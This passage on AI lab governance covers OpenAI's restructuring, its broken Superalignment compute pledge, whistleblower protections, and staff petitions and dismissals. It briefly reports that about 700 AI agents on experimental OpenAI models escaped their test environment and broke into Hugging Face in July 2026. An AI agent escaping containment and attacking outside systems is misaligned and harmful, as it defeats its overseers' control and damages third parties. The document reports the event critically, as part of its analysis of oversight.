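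OpenAI was also planning to free its for-profit business from the nonprofit's oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object to the revised plan, and the company completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

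The plan was a recapitalisation, a change in the kinds of ownership claim people hold on a company. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The old for-profit had capped investors' returns. Shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the Foundation with more than half the company.

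The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole right to appoint the company's directors, so its control does not depend on its 26 per cent stake. It can also remove directors, although Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that this right is not exclusive. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, such as changing the company's mission or selling the business.

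| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | Foundation's board | Nobody in the company |
| Release a model | Chief executive or someone they designate | Company's board, or the safety committee |
| Change the company's mission | Company's board and shareholders | Foundation's board |
| Sell control of the company | Company's board and shareholders | Foundation's board |
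| Give up the Class N shares | Foundation's board | A court, if an attorney general sues |

The last row is a weak point because the Foundation's directors may surrender control of the company if they judge that this serves the mission, and most of them also sit on the company's board. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can't veto these changes, but the notice gives the office time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court.

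The Safety and Security Committee remained part of the Foundation. It can halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its safety and security actions. Kolter, the committee's chair, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as the directors.

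The conditions also require the company to report every year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers to be available to meet California's attorney general each quarter. A majority of its directors must be independent, though the board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This is an odd answer to the boundary problem, because nearly all of these beneficiaries live outside Delaware and cannot vote for the official who represents them.

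### What the employees gained

California's memorandum gives staff no formal right to take part in OpenAI's decisions, whether through a board seat, a vote or consultation. Its references to employees mostly concern the jobs OpenAI brings to the state and the staff it must lend to the Foundation. Employees cannot count as independent directors, but the Foundation could still appoint one to the minority of board seats open to directors who are not independent. Altman, as chief executive, already holds one of these seats.

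Staff gained financially from the new structure because their shares can now grow in value without a cap, but the shares do not carry the right to appoint directors. An employee with a large holding therefore has more reason than before to care about the share price, but no more say over who runs the company. In disputes with management during 2026, staff still had to rely on petitions, resignations and internal complaints.

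The attorneys general strengthened the board's formal power but did little to reduce the leverage that defeated it in 2023. If the Foundation's directors dismissed Altman, they would again face employees who could leave and a powerful partner in Microsoft. Both would have uncapped shares to protect. A walkout might be harder to organise now that OpenAI employs thousands of people. The directors could also improve their chances by explaining their decision, which would not reduce their formal authority.

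### Testing the new structure

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman may have been an attempt to do so, and its failure strengthens Weissman's point. Kolter's later testimony that the safety committee had formally requested delays twice is evidence against it. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Without knowing which models it delayed, or for how long, it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever constrained the company much.

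The two boards still overlap heavily. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, but it means directors who supervise the company for the Foundation are often supervising themselves. In July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

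The agreement with California required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and also put him on the safety committee. Christiano works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. He is a more independent choice than another customer would have been, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counted only two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, out of 11.

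The safety committee faced its hardest challenge in July 2026, before Christiano arrived, when about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. The company patched a server that the agents had crashed and resumed testing on 7 July.

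The committee's best-known power, halting a release, did not apply here because the models had not been released to the public. Its remit also covers safety practices during development, but it can act on a failed experiment only if someone tells it in time. Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether anyone had. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. Taylor, the chair of both boards, had testified in May that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that puts the nonprofit's committee in charge of safety oversight.

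### The lawsuits and the share listing

Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its founding aims. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

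The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. After two hours' deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and on 18 May the judge adopted that verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

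State officials have since put more pressure on the company than Musk did. In June, 42 attorneys general were investigating its record on user safety, data and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). After the Hugging Face attack, California sued both the Foundation and the company. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He brought the case under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which also applies to companies without a charitable mission.

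OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering, which may take place in 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. Public shareholders would add to the pressure for profit that the Foundation is supposed to resist. Employees could eventually sell their stock on the open market instead of waiting for the company to arrange a sale. They were waiting for such a sale when the board dismissed Altman.

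## OpenAI's promise of computing power for long-term safety

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but by then the company has made many smaller decisions about which teams get its chips. Training new models, running ChatGPT and studying the safety of future systems all need the same specialised chips. In 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its chips to safety research on AI much smarter than people, and the team that led this research lasted less than a year.

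### The pledge of July 2023

The team, Superalignment, worked under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Common methods depend on people checking a model's work, so they fail once the model is much smarter than the people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The plan was to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised that, during those four years, a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" would go to this work. Leike called that "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

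The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The readings give very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year in 2023, and that amount then doubled each year, to 200, 400 and 800. Twenty per cent of the original amount each year would come to 80 units, about 5 per cent of the 1,500 available over the four years. Five per cent of the original amount each year would come to 20 units, or just over 1 per cent. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the computing power available over the four years would have expected 300 units.

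### Refusals and resignations

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the team's more ambitious ideas stalled.

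Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sam Altman's return in November 2023. Sutskever never came back to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win it a bigger budget. Another source said the team had lacked chips from the start. The sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the shortage itself is well supported, but the details of who refused what depend on the anonymous accounts.

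Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) noted that OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members, and merged its work into wider research. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

Long-term research is at a disadvantage in a quarterly budget because a team studying systems that do not exist yet may have little to show after three months, while a product team can point to waiting customers. New discoveries also make an old promise harder to keep. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, does not connect this with Superalignment's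 budget, but it gave OpenAI another valuable use for its chips in the same summer as the pledge. Leike had once argued that it is easier to ask for more computing power than to ask colleagues to stop work they are excited about, but when every chip is in use, the first request also requires someone else to stop work.

There is a reasonable case for putting products first, since they help to pay for the chips, but it does not excuse promising a large amount of computing power in 2023 and then refusing requests for it. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had also dissolved her AGI Readiness team, and that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. A lawyer cross-examining her asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive computing power, such as Microsoft supplied, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. A lab with no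 commercial partners might have had few chips to share out, which would have been a good reason to promise less.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman wanted to concentrate more on testing the models under development, with a "very tight feedback loop", than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. They may have been right about which research works better, but OpenAI had publicly committed its computing power to the harder, more distant problem.

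### Who could have enforced it

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power it was devoting to safety (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold it, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent to safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV reported. Neither gave the actual figure.

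Altman had a point, because the original announcement expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as additional. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could keep its promise with work unrelated to superintelligence, such as filtering abusive requests to a chatbot. The four years run until July 2027, so the company can still argue that it has time left. OpenAI clearly failed the team it set up to lead the work, but only OpenAI has the numbers that would show whether it has broken the literal promise.

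The same executives made the promise, set the budgets, refused the requests for more computing power and judged whether they had kept their word. The team could make proposals, but the pledge gave it no right to appeal a refusal. The nonprofit's board had the formal power to order the chief executive to deliver the chips. However, OpenAI had not promised to report the figures to the board or to let the team complain to it. The senators could send questions, but their letter did not oblige OpenAI to spend anything. Before enforcing the pledge, a court would have had to decide that a blog post was a binding promise to a particular party.

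The team therefore lacked a right to take its claim to someone who could order the executives to hand over the share. For instance, OpenAI could have let the head of the team appeal a refusal to a committee of directors, who would see the quarterly figures and could add the missing chips to the next budget.

### Four ways to protect a share

| Remedy | How it could have helped the team | Main weakness |
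|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum share | The team gets chips without having to win them each quarter | It can protect poor work |
| Veto for a safety committee | Directors hold up a release until the team has its share | A veto can stop a product but cannot hand out chips |
| Staff vote | Researchers can appeal to colleagues when managers refuse | Whoever controls hiring can control the result |
| Published figures | Outsiders notice the shortfall within months | Nobody has to act on it |

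A minimum share needs a clear definition. If it were a percentage of all the computing power OpenAI uses each quarter, the amount for safety would grow with the company, and there would be less room for argument than with a percentage of what OpenAI had secured by a certain day in 2023. The rule would also have to define long-term safety research, or managers could relabel other work as safety research.

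A veto over releases is a poor way to enforce the promise of computing power. OpenAI's committee gained that veto only after the Superalignment team had gone, and its members would be reluctant to stop a major product because a research team had received 12 per cent instead of the promised 20. A right to approve the yearly computing budget would be easier to use, since the committee could send the budget back without making customers wait.

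Publishing the share of computing power spent on long-term safety takes little effort, and the other remedies work poorly without it, because nobody can enforce or vote sensibly on a share they cannot see. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 were a partial step. In February it announced a grant to the Alignment Project, which funds independent researchers, and acknowledged that outsiders often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. That makes the share OpenAI spends internally more important.

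In August OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is easy to confuse with the old pledge, but the system supervises current models, whereas the pledge was for research on future ones. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing the system covers. If it covered a tenth, it would add 2 per cent to the total. OpenAI's two-week pause in some training shows that it will sometimes slow down for safety when a danger is close.

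Brockman said in September that "a lot of computing power" had gone into safety and alignment for Astra, the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. He gave no percentage, so the statement is as hard to check as the pledge was. Outsiders may soon be better able to check such claims. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI could ask them to verify the research budget too.

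Other companies' commitments mostly do not reserve computing power for long-term safety. Constantin reported that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down, but that statement concerns the pace of its training rather than how it divides its chips. A company could also meet every condition in its frontier safety policy and still spend almost nothing on problems ten years away.

### Putting the share to a vote

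Suppose a lab lets its 100 staff choose what share of its computing power goes to long-term safety. Forty-five want 5 per cent, 25 want 15 per cent and 30 want 30 per cent, and everyone prefers shares closer to their own first choice.

If each person simply names a figure, 5 per cent wins with 45 votes, although most staff want more. Votes between two options at a time give a different answer:

- **15 against 5:** the people who want 30 per cent join those who want 15, and 15 per cent wins by 55 votes to 45.
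- **15 against 30:** the people who want 5 per cent join those who want 15, and 15 per cent wins by 70 votes to 30.

The 15 per cent option beats both rivals because it is the choice of the median voter, the person in the middle when staff are ranked by their preferred percentage. A lower or higher option loses the votes of that person and of everyone whose preference is on the other side of 15 per cent.

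Now the lab hires 20 product staff who want 5 per cent. That option then beats 15 per cent by 65 votes to 55, though nobody has changed their mind. Eleven new hires would have been enough. If 11 people who want 30 per cent resigned instead, 5 per cent would win by 45 votes to 44. Researchers who leave in protest, as several did at OpenAI, would make it easier for their opponents to win the next vote. Managers who decide whom to hire could get the result they want without breaking any voting rule.

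Averaging everyone's answers would reduce the effect of hiring on the result. The average falls from 15 per cent to about 13 per cent when the 20 new staff arrive. But averaging rewards exaggeration, because someone who wants 30 per cent can pull the result up by asking for 100.

Voting gets harder when staff divide several budgets at once. For example, a company might have 120 staff in three teams of 40, working on safety, products and model training. Each team wants as much of the spare computing power as it can get, and the staff must choose between three plans.

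| Plan | Safety | Products | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Safety and product staff both do better under B than under A, so B beats A by 80 votes to 40. Safety and training staff prefer C to B, so C then beats B by the same margin. But product and training staff prefer A to C, returning the lab to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter ranks the options consistently.

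Unlike the single percentage, a division of chips among three teams has no middle position that a majority would defend. Whatever the plan, someone can propose taking chips from one team and splitting them between the other two, and two thirds of the staff will gain. If staff vote between two plans and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

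A guaranteed share for safety limits how much the other teams can take. If the lab fixes safety's share at exactly 20 per cent, only the split between products and training remains to be decided, so the options again lie on a single scale with a middle. With more than two other budgets, majority votes could still cycle between options, but they could not reduce safety's 20 per cent. A minimum share also reduces the effect of hiring. In the earlier example, a minimum of 10 per cent would rule out 5 per cent, and the enlarged staff would choose 10. The protection lasts only while the same majority cannot abolish the minimum, so changing it should require someone else's consent, such as the safety committee's.

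Guaranteed computing power can also keep bad research going. A team that gets its chips whatever it produces has less reason to drop a failing project or persuade sceptical colleagues. Even a good team may be unable to use its full share at first. It is unclear whether Superalignment's few dozen researchers could have made good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips in their first year. The lab could lend unused chips to other teams until the next quarter, and assign the share to a research problem instead of a particular team, so that a better group could take over. It could also ask outside reviewers to judge the work, but executives who pick the reviewers can still cut off the research by choosing people who will call it poor.

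## Petitions, resignations and the right to report concerns

The people who described the Superalignment team's missing chips spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Under OpenAI's contracts at the time, departing employees had good reason for that fear.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

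Staff without a vote can argue or leave, but under these agreements, a researcher who resigned and publicly explained why risked losing their equity. Those who resigned quietly could keep it, but outsiders would not learn why they had left.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause, though Vox then published company documents that contained it and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

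### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 a group of AI workers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, and do not punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
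2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. AI companies also have secrets that are dangerous to publish, such as ways around a model's safeguards. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

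OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Together with the changes to its exit agreements, the policy largely met the first request and partly met the second. OpenAI did not promise to tolerate the disclosures described in the fourth.

The letter argued that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate structures would not change this. It also argued that, until governments supervised the companies, company staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. Ferreras quotes these lines to support giving staff a share of control.

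### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, includes protections specifically for AI workers who report concerns. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

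These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

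Suppose an engineer who trains models discovers that her company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run. SB 53's whistleblower section probably doesn't cover her, because managing risk is not her job. California's general whistleblower law may still help, since it protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If she goes to a newspaper instead, neither law protects her.

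The European Union's rules are broader. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, with full protection from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, volunteers and former workers as well as employees. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous online channel since November 2025. They may also go public in some cases, such as when the authorities take no appropriate action within the time limit (usually three months) or when the public faces imminent danger. The protection works through member states' national laws, so a researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office but would have trouble using European law to fight a dismissal in California.

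US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover contractors and former staff nationwide and stop companies from using contracts to waive its protection. It does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | Which concerns | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for managing serious risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company |
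| AI Act and whistleblower directive (EU) | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | Inside the company, authorities, and the public under set conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, or failure to deal with a serious danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or inside the company |

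All three are designed for someone who knows a particular fact that the authorities do not. But much of the dissent in 2026 came from researchers who said publicly that the whole industry was moving too fast, which is not illegal and was not a secret.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, workers at several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers did not ask any company to slow down yet.

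A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, and by early August the blogger Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask compared early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). These shares are rough, but they are far below the 97 per cent of OpenAI staff who signed the letter of November 2023.

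The petition also had the support of company leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have been worried about future employers or online abuse rather than their managers.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* attributed one objection to the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who responded to company leaders' support by saying that they can slow down if they want to. The signatories answered that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That is a fair reason to want a common rule, but it doesn't explain why a chief executive couldn't also do more within their own company, such as by moving chips from training to safety research.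 Other critics asked why China would wait for American companies, or suspected the large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller ones out.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the petition too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The mild wording probably attracted many signatures, but it also makes them harder to interpret, because people who wanted to stop training that week could sign alongside people who expected never to need a slowdown.

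On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for more than the petition had. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

### Coxon's resignation

Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned in seven posts on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his charge that the two companies cared more about beating each other. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI.

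Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of the equity would have vested. The timing made the warning harder to dismiss as a way of talking up Anthropic's technology and its share price. It also shows that an ordinary vesting schedule can make leaving expensive, even without a clause like OpenAI's.

The reaction inside Anthropic surprised people most. Several colleagues backed Coxon publicly while keeping their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Amodei wrote of agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree", then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

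A resignation can tell people something they did not know, or shame a company into changing course. Here Amodei, the chief executive, already accepted most of the criticism, so there was little left to reveal. His stated reason for continuing was competition, which one departure does not affect. Anthropic had already had a smaller case in February, when Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned with a warning about a world in peril, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*.

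The outcry may have had more effect at OpenAI. On 12 September Altman said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, though the Hugging Face attack had already put it under pressure to do so. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

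### Brockman's cancelled donation

OpenAI's staff had a clearer success over political donations. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group expected another $25 million from them in early 2026. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and Brockman replied that the donation was personal.

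In June Brockman told staff in an internal Slack message that there were "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public on 30 September, when The New York Times reported it. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes Brockman as feeling "terrible" that the group had become a distraction for people at OpenAI. Outside critics were also applying pressure, but Brockman mentioned the effect on colleagues when announcing the decision, which is unusually direct evidence that staff objections mattered. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, also credits the employees.

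They had no formal right to object to how their president spent private money, so they won through persuasion and embarrassment alone. But the group kept the first $25 million, and it also had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* reported in October that the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. Some OpenAI staff promised in July to put together over $200,000, less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had already given, for a rival group called the Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan.

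### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had recently posted about AI safety on X. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

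The three rejected OpenAI's explanation a week later. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out both accounts.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to METR, the evaluation group. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was their technical contact, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing. In Wang's case, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department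 to remove it.

OpenAI said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leadership, including that it continue to work with outside researchers.

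Both accounts could be partly true. Reading an executive's email without a current reason is serious at any company, and a firm that handles dangerous models needs to control its information. But an employer that wants to remove a critic can often find a broken rule. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed less outspoken employees for similar breaches. Only the company has those records, so an independent investigator would need to see them.

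SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is correct. As safety researchers they may well count as covered employees, but the law does not protect reports to METR, a private nonprofit, or posts on X. The three would have a stronger case if they had also reported a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to a manager or the attorney general, and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

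The dismissals affect the people who remain, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Wang told former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next "without being told why". To avoid this effect, a company has to give specific reasons, at least to the people it dismisses and to someone independent who can check them.

### Who can afford to speak

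*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) traces the researchers' influence to a shortage of people who can build frontier models. Competition for the best pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and one OpenAI investor said chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. Companies have also let researchers post freely on X, where they can reach journalists and politicians without going through a press office.

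Staff say they used this position to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI says its policy follows from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources describe executives who expect some regulation anyway and want to shape it, so it is uncertain how much the researchers contributed to the change.

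Few other workers have this leverage. A junior engineer may have no vested equity and no public following. A foreign employee on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the United States. Resigning would hurt such employees more than it would hurt the company.

Contractors are in an even weaker position, because the AI company can end its agreement with their employer without dismissing anybody. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm, Sama. In September 2025 WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who rated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and conditions. These workers can know things that researchers do not, such as how often a model produces abuse or how little time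 a rater gets to check an answer. SB 53 protects only employees, so it does not cover most of these workers.

The issues that reach executives therefore tend to be the ones elite researchers care about. Chief executives sign petitions about the risk of extinction, while a data worker's complaint about trauma or pay may never leave the outsourcing firm.

### Influence without a mandate

Some people in Washington think the researchers already have too much power. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. Others complained that AI companies oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

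The complaint has some force. Nobody elected these researchers, and it is unclear whether they speak even for their colleagues. The 350 OpenAI employees in Trask's count were a small minority of more than 10,000, and the rest may have disagreed, been too busy to sign or never seen the petition. Who gets heard also depends on pay and fame, whereas democratic governance requires that everyone have an equal say.

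But the executives and donors whom the researchers opposed have no public mandate either. If Brockman had ignored his colleagues, one wealthy couple would have made the decision. The petition also asked a government to build the ability to slow AI, which would give elected officials more control over the pace of development. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, argued that democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should set that pace.

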